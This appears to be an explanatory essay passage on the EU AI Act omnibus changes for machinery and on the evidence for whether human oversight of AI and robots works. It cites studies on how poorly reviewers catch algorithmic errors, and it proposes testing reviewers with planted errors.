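The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation, which covers factory robots, to a different part of the Act's annex. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this exempts machinery from the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI, and a manufacturer shouldn't need a separate assessment under the Act. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the change and estimates that it will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, but complains that medical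 devices didn't get the same treatment. These devices might still get some of the same relief, because the Commission can now limit the Act's application in other product sectors where the rules overlap, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change also covers AI whose job is to protect people, and that workers can die if it fails. The Machinery Regulation still requires outside assessment of some safety components that learn, but a rule written specifically about human oversight no longer applies to such AI. How much protection workers lose will depend on the Commission, which is due to specify safeguards for machinery by 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

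### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Some critics think rules of this kind do harm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. Agencies adopt flawed software because a human will check it, and when it causes harm, the agencies and vendors can blame the human.

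The argument also applies to robots. Suppose a city would accept at most 50 serious errors a year from a fleet of delivery robots. A company's robots make 100, but it promises that remote reviewers will catch 70% of them, so the city expects 30 and approves the fleet. The reviewers catch only 30%. That leaves 70 errors, more than the city would knowingly have accepted, and each is recorded under a reviewer's name.

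The reviewers still prevent 30 errors, so sacking them would make the streets more dangerous. The city did the damage by relying on a catch rate that nobody had measured. Green's criticism is therefore a strong objection to using oversight to justify a risky machine, but a much weaker one to adding oversight to a machine that is acceptable without it.

#### What the experiments found

Most of the evidence suggests that people are poor at correcting a machine's errors. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants couldn't identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He also cites several studies in which people judged an algorithm's quality poorly and were bad at deciding when to correct it. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever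 of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues described a counterexample from outside the laboratory. They studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could notice when a score didn't fit because they had other information about the families, including what the caller had said, whereas an operator who sees only a red box has nothing to compare it with.

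None of these experiments involved robots. A robot's supervisor usually has less time than somebody reading a file, but she may find out sooner that she was wrong. She can see the car mount the kerb, whereas an official who refuses someone a benefit may never learn whether that was a mistake.

### Testing the overseer

Walter proposes using people to monitor AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Green similarly wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show evidence that any proposed oversight works and then obtain public approval. A city could do both before it admits robotaxis. An army could test its oversight but would be reluctant to publish the results, because an enemy could learn from them which mistakes the army's operators miss.

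Walter's rule is too strict if taken literally. A factory arm should keep its stop button even if no trial has proved the button's value. The rule makes more sense where a company or an army counts on a person to catch errors and so accepts a less reliable machine.

Testing a reviewer with planted errors is simple in principle. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. If she catches 14 of only 20, it could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

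Errors have to be as rare in the test as they are in real life, because people watch more closely when they expect to find something. If the machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a test with 100 errors requires 100,000 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. A company can finish in about a week by sharing the work among twenty reviewers, but it then learns the average rate at which they catch errors and little about any one of them. It also won't learn how a reviewer performs after five months of seeing few errors.

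The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a demand for such tests, but the article doesn't specify how a provider should prove effectiveness or how many errors an overseer has to catch. Longo warns that organisations tend to turn principles like human control into audit trails and checklists, which may demonstrate control only on paper. A log showing that a reviewer pressed "approve" 100,000 times would satisfy many auditors, but it would be better evidence of control if it also showed how many of the planted errors she approved.

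Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk systems need such oversight and nobody can make it work, people should put off using them. They also hold that whoever sets a system's limits must explain and justify those limits after a harm, even if she wasn't at fault. They think this closes the responsibility gap. It would close the gap in accountability, because somebody would always owe the victim an explanation, but it would leave the gap in blame unchanged. They largely accept this, since they separate the duty to explain from blameworthiness.

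A test result would also help assign blame. If a company finds that its reviewers catch 30% of errors but deploys the robots as though the reviewers caught 70%, it can't fairly blame a reviewer for missing one, because the managers who read the result knew she would miss most errors.
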